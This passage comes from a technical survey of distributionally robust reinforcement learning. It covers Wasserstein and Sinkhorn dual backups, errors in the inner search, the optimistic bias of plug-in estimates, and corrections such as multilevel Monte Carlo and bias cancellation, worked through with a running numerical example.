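*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that the shortcut is exact if the space is all of R^d and the loss, here −V, is convex and Lipschitz, which means that V is concave. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) gives another sufficient condition. For this one, V must fall from some point at an average slope approaching L over arbitrarily long distances. The adversary can then move a very small probability very far and still lower the expected value by nearly L per unit of Wasserstein distance.

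Neither condition is much use in discounted problems with bounded rewards. A bounded V cannot keep falling at a fixed slope over ever longer distances, and a bounded concave function on all of R^d is constant. For most learned value functions, the shortcut therefore gives only a lower bound, which can be very loose. If the ledge is a steep ramp on which V falls from 5 to 0 between x = 5 and x = 4.9, then L = 50 and the shortcut gives 7.4 − 25 = −17.6. The true worst value is about 4.88.

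Replacing L with the slope at the sampled states makes the result less pessimistic, but it is no longer a guaranteed bound. For balls that use a higher power of the distance, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) derives a bound with an average gradient size in place of L, plus correction terms that depend on how quickly the gradient changes. In the ledge example, the slopes at 10, 6 and 0 are 1, 1 and 0. With squared distance and ρ = 0.5, dropping the corrections gives about 6.93, but moving a probability of 0.25 from state 6 to just below 5 stays within the ball and lowers the mean to 5.9.

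### Errors in the inner search

In deep reinforcement learning, V(y) is typically the maximum over actions of a neural network's output. It can have many local minima, and adding λc(s′, y) does not generally remove them. The inner search is then non-convex, and a gradient method started at s′ may stop at the nearest local minimum.

The ledge shows how much this can matter. At λ = 2 and s′ = 6, moving slightly left lowers the value by 1 per unit of distance but adds a penalty of 2. A gradient search therefore stays at 6 and returns 6, although the true minimum is 2, at a state just below 5. The search also stays at its starting point for state 10, and for every other λ above 1. If the algorithm then optimizes λ from these results, it settles on λ = 1 and reports a worst value of 6.9, as it would if there were no ledge.

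For a fixed λ, an incomplete search over y can only make the estimate too high, because any y it returns gives a value at least as large as the true minimum. An error in λ alone can only lower the result, as with the KL dual. A Wasserstein backup with an approximate inner search can therefore err in either direction, so it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

Like a poor search, a restricted search gives an optimistic estimate of the worst case. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* makes this point about replacing the ball with a smaller set, such as the distributions that only shift each data point. *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (2026), which trains a controller for electric vehicles, searches only a bounded set around each sampled scenario and varies λ over time. A search that reached less than one unit from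 state 6 would miss the ledge. Such a limit is justified if real scenarios cannot shift any further, but then it should be part of the uncertainty set's definition.

Yang's reformulation avoids local search, but its constraints raise the same difficulty. In terms of values, it introduces one number for each sample s′ and maximizes the average of these numbers minus λρ. Each number must be at most V(y) + λc(s′, y) for every possible y, which gives infinitely many constraints in a continuous space. Yang suggests handling them by discretization or sampling, but omitting any constraint may let a number rise too high.

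### Q-learning with a finite list of states

If there are only finitely many states, an algorithm can carry out the inner search by checking all of them. Neufeld and Sester's robust Q-learning does this. It takes the nominal model p as an input and follows a trajectory drawn from it. Each step of the trajectory leads to one update:

1. In state x, take action a and observe the next state s′.
2. For every state y, compute f(y) = r(x, a, y) + γ max_b Q(y, b). The reward may depend on the next state here, so it goes inside the worst case.
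3. Find the λ that maximizes the average, over all next states z under p, of min over y of {f(y) + λc(z, y)}, minus λρ. Neufeld and Sester use a standard numerical optimizer for this.
4. Move Q(x, a) part of the way towards min over y of {f(y) + λc(s′, y)} − λρ, and leave all other entries of Q unchanged.

Step 3 finds the best λ using the whole next-state distribution, and step 4 then computes the target using only the observed s′. The target is unbiased because, for a fixed λ, the dual is an average over next states, so the target's mean is the dual at that λ. Since step 3 has found the best λ, this mean is the robust backup of the current Q.

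Neufeld and Sester prove that Q converges to the optimal robust Q-function with probability one if, for every state-action pair, the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. The first condition requires the trajectory to visit every pair infinitely often. If it does, step sizes of 1/(1 + n), where n counts the visits to a pair, meet both conditions.

The algorithm's main limitation is that it needs p. An agent with a complete table of p could also apply the robust backup to every pair without sampling. In a continuous space, neither the table nor the exhaustive inner search is available.

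In one of Neufeld and Sester's examples, the Wasserstein radius has units that are easy to interpret. The state is the number of heads in ten coin tosses, and the nominal coin is fair. Changing the probability of heads from 0.5 to h gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance 10|h − 0.5| from the nominal one. A radius of 1 therefore includes every coin with h between 0.4 and 0.6, along with many distributions that no set of identical coins can produce.

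*Robust Q-learning for Mean-Field Control under Wasserstein Uncertainty in Common Noise* (Laurière, Neufeld and Park, 2026) extends the approach to large populations of cooperating agents. It uses a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of a random shock that hits all agents at once.

### Moving sampled states by gradient

Hou, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint*, use the dual in continuous state spaces by interpreting it in terms of perturbed states. The worst case over transition distributions equals an average over ordinary transitions in which each next state is displaced. Earlier methods also perturbed the agent's states during training, but did so heuristically. Here the multiplier λ ties the size of the displacements to a ball of transition distributions.

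Their algorithm trains two networks, a critic that estimates V and an actor that chooses actions. The paper works with costs to be minimized. In terms of rewards, and with half the squared distance as the transport cost, the budget is ρ²/2 and one update goes as follows:

1. Take an action, observe the next state s′, and start the search at y = s′ or at a chosen offset from it.
2. Change y by gradient steps that lower V(y) + (λ/2)‖y − s′‖².
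3. Form the target r + γ[V(y) + (λ/2)‖y − s′‖² − λρ²/2].
4. Raise λ if the average transport cost exceeds the budget, and lower it if the cost falls short.
5. Train the critic to match the target, and use the difference between target and current estimate to improve the actor.

The paper's pseudocode updates λ in the opposite direction from what its gradient implies, and its closed-form solution for the displaced state has the same sign problem. Anyone implementing the method should therefore rederive the signs.

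Hou and colleagues note that the inner search becomes easy when λ is large, which corresponds to a small radius. The squared distance then adds more upward curvature than V can cancel, so the objective has only one local minimum. This requires a limit on how fast the gradient of V changes. No such limit exists at a ledge or at the kinks of a piecewise-linear network, so for these functions no finite λ guarantees a single minimum, and the starting point of the search matters. In a cart-pole balancing task, Hou and colleagues start the search at an offset in the two velocity coordinates, which they chose from their knowledge of the simulator.

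They also recommend using one action and one next state per update for speed. This brings back the double-sampling problem, because the critic's update multiplies an error by its gradient, and both are computed from the same next state. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) derives how the worst-case value changes with the policy. This derivative uses the current worst-case distribution but doesn't require differentiating that distribution.

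### Sinkhorn regularization

The remaining option is to replace the search over y with sampling. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning* (Lu, Sester and Zhang, 2025) does this for continuous states and a finite set of actions. It measures distance between distributions with the Sinkhorn distance, which adds a penalty to the average transport distance. The penalty is δ times the KL divergence of the transport plan from a plan that draws every destination from a fixed distribution ν, regardless of the starting point. The dual comes from *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021).

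In that dual, the inner minimum becomes

−λδ log E_ν[exp(−(V(Y) + λ‖s′ − Y‖)/(λδ))],

where Y is a candidate next state drawn from ν. This is the penalized KL formula of the previous section, with price λδ, applied to value plus transport cost. It acts as a soft minimum, in which candidates with a low total count most but all candidates contribute. The rest of the dual is unchanged: average over s′ under p, subtract λρ and maximize over λ. As δ shrinks to zero, the result approaches the Wasserstein worst case, provided ν gives some probability to every region of the state space.

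The radius has a slightly different meaning here, because the Sinkhorn distance from p to itself is generally above zero, so a ball with too small a radius is empty. In the ledge example with ν uniform on [0, 10] and δ = 0.1, the smallest radius with a non-empty ball is about 0.43, and the worst value at ρ = 0.5 is about 6.85. With δ = 0.01, the smallest radius is about 0.07, and the worst value at ρ = 0.5 is about 4.93, close to the Wasserstein answer of 4.8. Changing δ while keeping ρ fixed therefore also changes the amount of robustness.

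Lu and colleagues build this dual into the deep Q-network algorithm, a form of Q-learning that trains a neural network on stored transitions. For each stored transition (x, a, s′), their robust version

1. draws candidate next states and computes their distances to s′;
2. evaluates the reward and the best Q-value at every candidate, using a slowly updated copy of the network;
3. maximizes the dual over λ by Newton's method, starting from the λ it last stored for this transition;
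4. takes a gradient step that moves Q(x, a) towards the result.

Unlike ordinary Q-learning, the algorithm must compute the reward at candidate states that never occurred. But it needs only one next state from each state-action pair, because the candidates come from ν and the stored s′ is used only to compute the distances.

Sampling can still miss bad states. For small δ, most of the weight in the soft minimum usually lies close to s′, so Lu and colleagues draw some candidates there, at an average distance of δ times the dimension of the state. With δ = 0.01, such candidates around state 6 would practically never reach the ledge. In their financial applications, they therefore add candidates that cover all of ν and, where extreme outcomes matter, its tails. They then reweight the candidates to correct for the mixture. Even with correct weights, an estimate of the soft minimum from finitely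 many candidates is too high on average, because −log is convex.

With few candidates, the estimated smallest radius for a transition can also exceed ρ, in which case the sampled dual has no finite maximum. Lu and colleagues discard such transitions and start training only if more than 99.5 percent of a large test sample would be kept. They warn that discarding transitions introduces its own bias if those with bad outcomes are discarded more often.

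Choosing λ separately for each stored transition, as Lu and colleagues do, causes a further error. Neufeld and Sester instead choose λ using the whole of p. Lu and colleagues show that separate choices make the average target at least as high as the true backup, and that drawing more candidates does not generally close the gap. In the ledge example, the gap remains even with a perfect inner search. If the stored next state is 10, the best target for that transition alone is 9. For 6 it is 3, and for 0 it is 0. The average is 5.7, compared with the correct 4.8. The average is too high because choosing λ separately gives each next state its own transport budget of 0.5, whereas the real adversary has one budget for the whole distribution and uses most of it on state 6.

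## Why is the plug-in estimate too optimistic on average?

The plug-in estimate replaces the nominal model p with the empirical distribution of n sampled next states, then computes the robust backup exactly. In a continuous space, n can exceed 1 only with a generative model. As n grows, the estimate approaches the true backup. For a fixed n, its average is generally too high, so an agent that relies on it underestimates how bad the worst case is.

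In the running example with a total-variation ball, ρ = 0.2 and a lowest value known to be 0, the true worst mean is 5.4. With one sampled next state, the adversary moves probability 0.2 from the observed state to the worst one, so the plug-in estimate is 8, 4.8 or 0, depending on which state was observed. These estimates average 5.92 under the nominal probabilities. With two sampled next states, the average is 5.61.

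### Convexity in the nominal model

When the dual variables are held fixed, the total variation and Wasserstein dual objectives above are each an average under p minus a constant, which is linear in p. The KL objective contains −β times the logarithm of an average under p, and the chi-square objective contains minus the square root of an average under p. Both terms are convex in p because the logarithm and the square root are concave.

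The robust backup is the supremum of these convex functions over the dual variables, so it is also convex. If p is a mixture of p₁ and p₂, each function's value at p is at most the same mixture of its values at p₁ and p₂. Those values are at most the backups at p₁ and p₂, so the backup at p is at most the same mixture of those backups.

Jensen's inequality states that the expected value of a convex function of a random quantity is at least the function's value at the quantity's mean. The empirical distribution is random with mean p, so the expected plug-in value is at least the true backup. The argument assumes that V was fixed before the samples were drawn. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also notes that centring the uncertainty set on an empirical model gives a biased estimate, and its convergence proofs require an estimator without this bias.

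The bias can also be seen as overfitting of the dual variable, the clipping level α. In the example, using α = 10, the best level for the true p, on every sample would give an average of exactly 5.4. The plug-in estimate instead picks the α that gives the highest result on each sample. For two draws of state 6, choosing α = 6 instead of 10 raises the result from 4 to 4.8. The result rises from 1 to 1.8 for one draw of 6 and one of 0, and from −2 to 0 for two draws of 0. The whole bias is the sum of these gains weighted by their probabilities of 0.16, 0.08 and 0.01, which is 0.21.

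The bias disappears if there is no dual variable to choose and the remaining expression is linear. The penalized total-variation backup, E_p[min(V, λ)], meets both conditions, so its sample average is unbiased for any n.

### The size of the bias under total variation

For total variation with a known lowest value, Wang proves that the bias lies between 0 and span/(4√n), where the span is the difference between the highest and lowest values of V. This bound does not depend on the number of states. The proof uses the tail form of the backup. If V is shifted so that its lowest value is 0, and G(τ) is the nominal probability that V exceeds τ, then the backup is the integral of (G(τ) − ρ)₊ over τ from 0 to the span. The plug-in estimate replaces G(τ) with Ĝ(τ), the fraction of sampled next states whose value exceeds τ.

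1. Fix one threshold τ. Each sample either exceeds it or does not, so Ĝ(τ) is an average of n independent zeros and ones with mean G(τ). Its standard deviation is at most 1/(2√n), and so is its mean absolute error.
2. The function (z − ρ)₊ is convex in z. By Jensen's inequality, the expected value of (Ĝ − ρ)₊ is at least (G − ρ)₊, so the bias at this threshold is not negative.
3. For the upper limit, write (z − ρ)₊ as half of (z − ρ) + |z − ρ|. The linear parts cancel on average, which leaves half the difference between the expected value of |Ĝ − ρ| and |G − ρ|. By the triangle inequality, this is at most half the mean absolute error, or 1/(4√n).
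4. Integrate over all thresholds. The bias at each one lies between 0 and 1/(4√n), and the range of thresholds has length span.

The same samples determine Ĝ at every threshold, but this dependence doesn't affect the argument because linearity of expectation doesn't require independence. The proof uses only tail probabilities, which depend on the one-dimensional distribution of V, so it doesn't need to estimate p itself. Estimating p in total variation would take a number of samples that grows with the number of states, which is infeasible in a continuous space.

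Wang also shows that the rate 1/√n can occur. Let V take the values 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let ρ = 1/2, so that the true backup is 0. If K of the n samples have value 1, the plug-in estimate is (K/n − 1/2)₊. This is positive when more than half the samples are 1 and is otherwise 0, the correct value. No negative errors offset the positive ones, so the average error is close to 1/√(8πn), or about 0.02 for n = 100.

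This example is close to the worst case because ρ equals a tail probability, so every small sampling error on one side matters. In the running example, the tail probabilities are 0.9 below 6 and 0.5 between 6 and 10, so ρ = 0.5 equals one of them and ρ = 0.2 does not.

| Next states per estimate | Mean estimate, ρ = 0.2 (true value 5.40) | Mean estimate, ρ = 0.5 (true value 2.40) | Upper bound on the bias |
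|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.92 | 3.70 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 2.93 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 5.40 | 2.65 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 5.40 | 2.48 | 0.25 |

With ρ = 0.2, a threshold contributes bias only if the sampled fraction is below 0.2 even though the true fraction is 0.5 or 0.9. The probability of this decreases exponentially with n.

If V has a continuous distribution, G(τ) always crosses ρ, typically at a single threshold. Only thresholds where G is within about 1/√n of ρ contribute much to the bias. If V has enough density there, these thresholds span a range of width proportional to 1/√n, and each has a bias of that order, so the total shrinks like 1/n. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves a 1/n bound on the bias of the same estimate for ordinary loss functions under a similar condition, that the quantiles of the loss change smoothly with the level. In the table, the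 bias shrinks slowly at ρ = 0.5 because the quantile of V jumps from 6 to 10 there.

### No fixed number of samples gives an unbiased estimate

No function of a single sampled next state is an unbiased estimator of the backup. This follows from Wang's argument in the discussion of the duals, because the expected value of any such function is linear in p, whereas the backup is nonlinear in p.

A similar argument extends the result to any fixed number of samples and to all four distances. Let V take the values 0 and 1, and let x be the nominal probability of value 1. The expected value of any function of n independent draws is a polynomial in x of degree at most n. The total-variation backup is (x − ρ)₊, which is 0 up to x = ρ and positive above it. A polynomial that is 0 on an interval is 0 everywhere, so no function of the draws has this backup as its expected value for every x. The KL backup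 is also 0 up to x = 1 − exp(−ρ), and the chi-square backup up to x = ρ/(1 + ρ), because the adversary can then put all the probability on value 0. If the state space has only two states, at distance 1, the Wasserstein backup is also (x − ρ)₊.

The argument leaves two ways out, which corrections exploit: drawing a random number of samples, or using information about p from elsewhere.

### The bias under KL

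The KL plug-in estimate starts with a larger bias. With a single next state, it is just V(s′), which averages 7.4 in the running example, compared with a true value of 5.91 at ρ = 0.1. With two next states, the average is 6.72.

The small-radius approximation, which subtracts √(2ρ) standard deviations of V from the mean, helps explain these numbers. Wang and Zhang (2026) build an algorithm on it in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*. The sample mean is unbiased, but a small sample is on average less spread out than the distribution it came from, so the estimate subtracts too little. With a single next state, there is no spread and it subtracts nothing. In the example, the approximation gives a bias of 1.39 for one sample and 0.70 for two, while the exact figures are 1.49 and 0.81.

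Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, give explicit bounds for finite spaces. Let p_min be the smallest nonzero probability that the nominal model gives to any next state or reward. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor in the number of states or rewards,

- the variance of the plug-in backup is at most (1 + span²)/(p_min² n), where the span is that of the discounted values and rewards lie between 0 and 1;
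- its bias is at most (1 + span)/(p_min³ n), provided ρ is below p_min/24.

The standard deviation therefore shrinks like 1/√n and the bias like 1/n, which is faster than Wang's general bound for total variation. Neither bound grows as ρ approaches 0. Earlier sample-size bounds for KL balls did grow, even though the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning in that limit.

The drawback is that the bias bound depends on p_min. In the running example p_min is 0.1, so the bound covers only radii below 0.0042. With the paper's constant of 4,480, the bound would fall below 10, the whole range of V, only after about 9 million samples per state-action pair. The result is therefore informative about the rate of the bias but not its size in practice. If next states have a density, there is no smallest probability and the bound does not apply. The paper suggests a minimum-density condition for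 continuous rewards.

Jiao and Li criticize the condition on ρ because it limits where the result applies. Wang and colleagues defend it, arguing that a larger radius can make policies too cautious and that the adversary should not be able to eliminate outcomes that are possible under p. In their simulations of a four-state problem, they also use ρ = 0.1, which violates the condition, and the error still falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

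Some dependence on rare states is unavoidable for KL. Suppose a next state of value 0 has probability 10⁻¹² and all others have value 1. A KL adversary with ρ = 0.1 raises that probability to about 0.005, but a million samples will almost certainly miss the state, so the plug-in estimate will be 1.

For chi-square uncertainty sets, *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives a bound on the bias that doesn't depend on the smallest probability. The bound is proportional to √((1 + ρ) log n / n) times the largest possible loss. When a chi-square penalty replaces the radius constraint, the bound falls as 1/n and has the penalty coefficient in its denominator.

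### Errors in the value function

So far, V has been a fixed function, and the only randomness has come from the sampled next states. During learning, V(s′) is the maximum over actions b of an estimated Q(s′, b), and errors in these estimates create a second upward bias. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is 6 with probability 3/4 and 4 with probability 1/4, so it averages 5.5. With ten such actions, it averages almost 6.

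This bias also affects ordinary Q-learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) derives it from Jensen's inequality, since a maximum is a convex function of its arguments. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator in Online* (2025) reports an experiment that adds zero-mean noise to the action values when computing targets. The noise has little effect on targets that average over the policy's own actions, because averaging does not favour positive errors as taking the maximum does.

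Errors in V have the opposite effect and lower the backup on average. For a fixed p, the backup is a minimum of averages that are linear in V, so it is concave in V, and zero-mean errors reduce its expected value. Suppose there are two equally likely next states, each worth 5, and each value is estimated with an independent error of plus or minus 1. A KL radius above log 2 (about 0.69) allows all the weight to go on either state, so the backup equals the lower of the two estimates, which averages 4.5.

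The adversary can exploit only errors that differ between next states. Wang notes that raising V by a constant everywhere raises the backup by the same constant. So if maximization inflates the values of all next states by about the same amount, robustness offers no protection at any radius. A fail-state with its value fixed at 0 helps slightly under total variation. If p never leads to it, inflating the values of all other states by c raises the backup by only (1 − ρ)c before discounting.

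The number of actions, the radius and the correlation between errors determine which effect is larger. The sign of the plug-in bias is therefore certain for one backup of a fixed value function, but not for every intermediate step of a noisy learning process.

### Accumulation over iterations

Suppose that in each round an algorithm draws a fresh batch of n next states for every state-action pair and moves Q part of the way towards the plug-in backup. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the random fluctuations average out, which also removes the bias from maximizing over noisy action values. The plug-in bias remains because the plug-in estimate is too optimistic on average. Q therefore converges to the fixed point Q̄ of the expected plug-in backup instead of the true robust Q-function Q\*.

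Q̄ is never below Q\*. The expected plug-in backup of Q\* is at least the true backup of Q\*, which is Q\* itself. Since raising a Q-function never lowers its backup, applying the expected plug-in backup again never lowers the result, and repeated applications converge to Q̄.

Let b be the largest bias over all state-action pairs in a single backup of Q\*. The expected plug-in backup is a γ-contraction, so the gap between Q̄ and Q\* is at most b plus γ times itself. The gap is therefore at most b/(1 − γ), which is 100b for γ = 0.99. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a finite number of rounds, the bias adds at most 2b/(1 − γ) to the error.

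The gap can reach the limit of b/(1 − γ). Wang and colleagues run one of their KL experiments in an environment with two states, where the agent earns a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state, and every action leads to either state with probability 1/2. With a total-variation ball of radius ρ = 1/2 in the same environment, the adversary can always send the agent to the bad state, so the true robust values are 1 and 0. The two values always differ by exactly 1, so each backup is an instance of Wang's example with values 0 and 1. For n = 100, each estimate is 0.02 too high on average before discounting. With γ = 0.99, the learned values converge to about 2.97 and 1.97. More rounds do not reduce this error. Because the bias falls like 1/√n, reducing the error to a tenth requires batches 100 times as large.

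*Faithful Decoding* (2026) reports a similar effect for a different nonlinear operator, a maximum over sampled next states in a model of equilibrium prices. The one-step bias appeared to accumulate, and the computed prices were systematically higher than the true solution.

Accumulated bias also determines how many samples an algorithm needs. In the error bound of Wang and colleagues for KL, the bias term depends on the batch size n but not on the number of rounds. Because their bias bound falls like 1/n, they can reach an accuracy of ε with n and the number of rounds both proportional to 1/ε, so the total number of samples is proportional to 1/ε². Wang's algorithm for games with several players has only the 1/√n bound for total variation, so its batch size and number of rounds are both proportional to 1/ε², and the total grows like 1/ε⁴. With ρ = 0 the bias vanishes, one next state per round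 is enough, and the total is again proportional to 1/ε².

An offline dataset in a continuous space has only about one next-state sample per state-action pair (n ≈ 1), so larger batches are not available. With KL, each target equals the ordinary one, so repeated plug-in backups converge to the ordinary Q-function, with no robustness at any radius. With total variation and a lowest value of 0, each backup multiplies the next state's value by 1 − ρ, so the backups converge to the ordinary Q-function for a discount factor of γ(1 − ρ). For γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.2, this discount factor is about 0.79. The lower discount factor makes the agent more short-sighted, but the agent still rates a safe action and a risky one equally if their average outcomes are the same.

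## How can the bias be removed or reduced?

No fixed number of next states gives an unbiased estimate for every nominal model, so some researchers draw a random number of next states or reuse information about p from earlier transitions. Others accept a small bias or change the uncertainty set to avoid the problem.

### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Let B_m be the average plug-in estimate from m next states. In the running example with a KL ball and ρ = 0.1, B_1 is 7.40 and B_2 is 6.72, and the averages approach the true value, 5.91, as m grows. The true value is therefore B_1 plus an infinite sum of corrections:

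B_1 + (B_2 − B_1) + (B_4 − B_2) + (B_8 − B_4) + …

Multilevel Monte Carlo picks one correction at random and scales it up to stand in for the whole sum. Liu and colleagues brought the idea to robust reinforcement learning in *Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* (2022). In the version that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, one estimate takes four steps:

1. Draw a level N from a geometric distribution, so that N = n has probability w_n = g(1 − g)^n.
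2. Draw 2^(N+1) next states from the simulator.
3. Compute the plug-in estimate from the full batch and from each half of it. Let D_N be the full-batch estimate minus the average of the two half-batch estimates.
4. Return V(s′₁) + D_N/w_N, where s′₁ is the first next state in the batch.

At level n, the full batch has 2^(n+1) next states and each half has 2^n, so D_n has mean B_{2^(n+1)} − B_{2^n}. The estimator selects level n with probability w_n and divides D_n by w_n. These factors cancel, so the mean of D_N/w_N is the sum of the means of all the D_n, which telescopes to the true value minus B_1. The mean of V(s′₁) is B_1, because the KL plug-in estimate from one next state is that state's value. These two means add up to the true value.

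A single estimate can be far off. Suppose g = 5/8, the level is 0 and the two next states are 10 and 0. The half-batch estimates average 5 and the full-batch estimate is 2.80, so D_0 is −2.20. Dividing by w_0 = 0.625 gives −3.52. The final estimate is 6.48 if state 10 was sampled first and −3.52 if state 0 was sampled first, although no true backup here can be negative.

### Choosing the level distribution

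g has to keep both the variance and the expected number of samples finite. If the backup were linear in p, D_n would be zero, since the full batch is an even mixture of its halves. For a smooth nonlinear backup, D_n is proportional to the square of the difference between the halves. That difference shrinks like 2^(−n/2), so D_n shrinks like 2^(−n).

Level n adds the mean of D_n², divided by w_n, to the estimator's mean square. This term is proportional to 4^(−n)/(1 − g)^n, so its sum over n is finite only if g is below 3/4. Level n also adds w_n × 2^(n+1) to the expected number of next states sampled. This term is proportional to (2(1 − g))^n, so its sum is finite only if g is above 1/2.

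Liu and colleagues chose g below 1/2, so each level added more to the expected number of samples than the level before, making that number infinite for a single update. Wang and colleagues fixed this by choosing g between 1/2 and 3/4. At g = 5/8, an estimate uses five next states on average. Their model also has random rewards with their own KL ball, which require another five samples on average, so each update uses an average of ten samples per state-action pair.

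The variance calculation fails where the backup has a kink. Under KL, the adversary can put all its weight on the lowest next-state value if that value's nominal probability is at least exp(−ρ). The kink occurs when the probability is exactly exp(−ρ), and D_n then shrinks only at a rate of roughly 2^(−n/2). At that rate, the variance is infinite for every g above 1/2, so no g meets both requirements.

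Wang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that 1 − exp(−ρ) is at most half of the smallest positive probability p_min, which limits ρ to about 0.051 in the running example. They conjecture that their bounds hold without this assumption, and say that their argument extends to all but finitely many radii.

### The sample bound and the inventory test

For S states and A actions, Wang and colleagues prove that an expected number of samples proportional to

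S × A / (ε² (1 − γ)⁵ p_min⁶ ρ⁴)

is enough for a root-mean-square error of at most ε in the largest entry of the Q-table, up to logarithmic factors and the scale of the rewards. It was the first finite-sample guarantee for robust Q-learning without an estimated transition model. The powers of p_min and ρ make it very pessimistic. Halving p_min multiplies the bound by 64, and halving ρ multiplies it by 16. Wang and colleagues themselves expect that the true dependence on ρ disappears as ρ approaches 0.

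Their inventory test compares the repaired algorithm with that of Liu and colleagues. A shop holds 0 to 7 items, orders more each day and faces demand that is uniform between 0 and 7. Each order costs 3, each item left over costs 1 and each lost sale costs 2. They ran 300 independent trajectories with γ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5. For the same number of samples, the repaired algorithm had a smaller error, which fell in proportion to one over the square root of that number. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues occasionally drew a huge batch of samples for a single update, with almost no gain in accuracy.

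The test uses ρ = 0.5, which is outside the theorem's conditions. The smallest transition probability is 1/8, so the theorem only covers ρ up to about 0.065. The good result therefore supports the conjecture that the condition is stronger than necessary.

The theorem does not cover next-state distributions with a density, because they have no p_min. The estimator needs only next-state values, so an agent with a simulator can still compute it for any state-action pair in a continuous space. Regression on unbiased estimates from many pairs would recover the robust backup, provided their variance is finite. An offline dataset does not allow this, since even level 0 requires two next states from the same pair.

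### Truncated multilevel estimates

Capping the level at L removes the risk of an enormous batch. If the estimator makes no correction for levels above L, the telescoping sum stops there and the estimator's mean is B_{2^(L+1)}. The estimator then has exactly the same bias as a plug-in estimate from the largest batch, although it rarely draws a batch that large.

The cap also makes g = 1/2 usable. Each level then adds one next state to the expected number drawn, so the total grows in proportion to L. Even at a kink, where D_n shrinks like 2^(−n/2), each level adds a roughly constant amount to the variance. If the running example uses a total-variation ball, with the one-sample plug-in estimate in place of V(s′₁) and L = 13, the largest batch has 16,384 next states. For a batch of that size, the bias is at most 0.02 by Wang's general bound. The estimator draws about 14 next states on average.

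*Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) uses truncated estimates for total-variation and Wasserstein balls. The agent maximizes the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum, but the inner minimization is the same. With a simulator and a cap that grows logarithmically as the target error ε shrinks, the paper's Q-learning algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The result requires finite state and action spaces, limits on the radius, and a nominal model that mixes well under every sequence of policies.

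### Cancelling the leading terms of the bias

Combining plug-in estimates from batches of different sizes can also reduce the bias. If the bias with n next states is c/n plus smaller terms, the 1/n term cancels when the estimate from n next states is subtracted from twice the estimate from 2n. In the KL example, the averages for one and two next states give 2 × 6.72 − 7.40 = 6.04, which is much closer to 5.91 than either average.

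*Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (Roch, Atia and Wang, 2026) extends this to K + 1 batch sizes, each double the last, with weights that cancel the bias terms in 1/n, 1/n², …, 1/n^K. With three sizes, the weights are 1/3, −2 and 8/3. The estimator reuses the smaller batches as parts of the largest one. For KL and chi-square balls, and with a simulator, the paper derives a total sample size whose exponent in 1/ε approaches 2 as ε shrinks.

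The cancellation in this derivation works for a fixed dual variable β, but their algorithm combines the estimates separately for each β on a grid and then takes the largest result. The maximum tends to select values of β with positive errors, which brings back an upward bias of order 1/n. In the running example with one and two next states, combining before maximizing gives an average of 6.43, while maximizing each plug-in estimate before combining gives the 6.04 above. Their bias bound omits this effect, so the improved sample size is doubtful for the algorithm as described.

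Roch and colleagues also state that truncated multilevel estimates would need about 1/ε³ samples in their algorithm. They count every estimate as if it drew the largest possible batch. Xu and colleagues get a better rate because they count the average batch, which is much smaller.

### Larger batches with less noise

Wang and colleagues (2024) go back to plug-in estimates and control the bias through the batch size. For KL balls, this replaces the factor 1/(p_min⁶ ρ⁴) in the multilevel bound with 1/p_min³. The method is also simpler to implement.

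A second algorithm in the paper reduces the noise with a technique that Wainwright developed for ordinary Q-learning. It occasionally uses a large batch to estimate the backup of a reference Q-function. In between, it uses small batches to estimate only the difference between the backups of the current and reference Q-functions, evaluating both on the same next states. Most of the noise cancels when the two functions are close. This lowers the power of 1/(1 − γ) in the bound from five to four, a reduction by a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99. The algorithm still requires a simulator, a finite space and a small radius.

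### Two-time-scale updates

An agent that follows a single trajectory cannot draw a batch, but it can store a dual variable for every state-action pair and adjust it at each visit. Under total variation, this variable is the clipping level α, and its best value is a quantile of V, so the agent can update it with one step of quantile regression per visit. With ρ = 0.2, the agent raises α by 0.8 of a step when the observed next-state value is above α, and lowers it by 0.2 of a step otherwise.

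The agent also moves Q(s, a) towards the target given by the current α, but in much smaller steps than it uses for α. Q therefore changes slowly enough for α to stay nearly settled. Each target uses one next state, and the bias fades as α approaches its optimum.

Yang and colleagues (2023) use this approach with penalized φ-divergences. Jiao and Li report that the error for chi-square shrinks like t^(−1/3) after t steps, compared with t^(−1/2) for ordinary Q-learning, so halving the error takes eight times as many steps rather than four. The bound on the number of samples also contains the ninth power of 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the long-run frequency of the rarest state-action pair. If that pair appears half as often, the bound rises by a factor of 512. A three-time-scale algorithm by Liang and colleagues (2023) also learns from a single trajectory, but Wang and Zhang note that its analysis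 proves convergence without giving a rate.

Wang and Zhang recover the t^(−1/2) rate by solving an easier problem, in which a small-radius approximation replaces the KL worst case. The approximation has no dual variable and depends only on the means of V and V². One sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of each mean.

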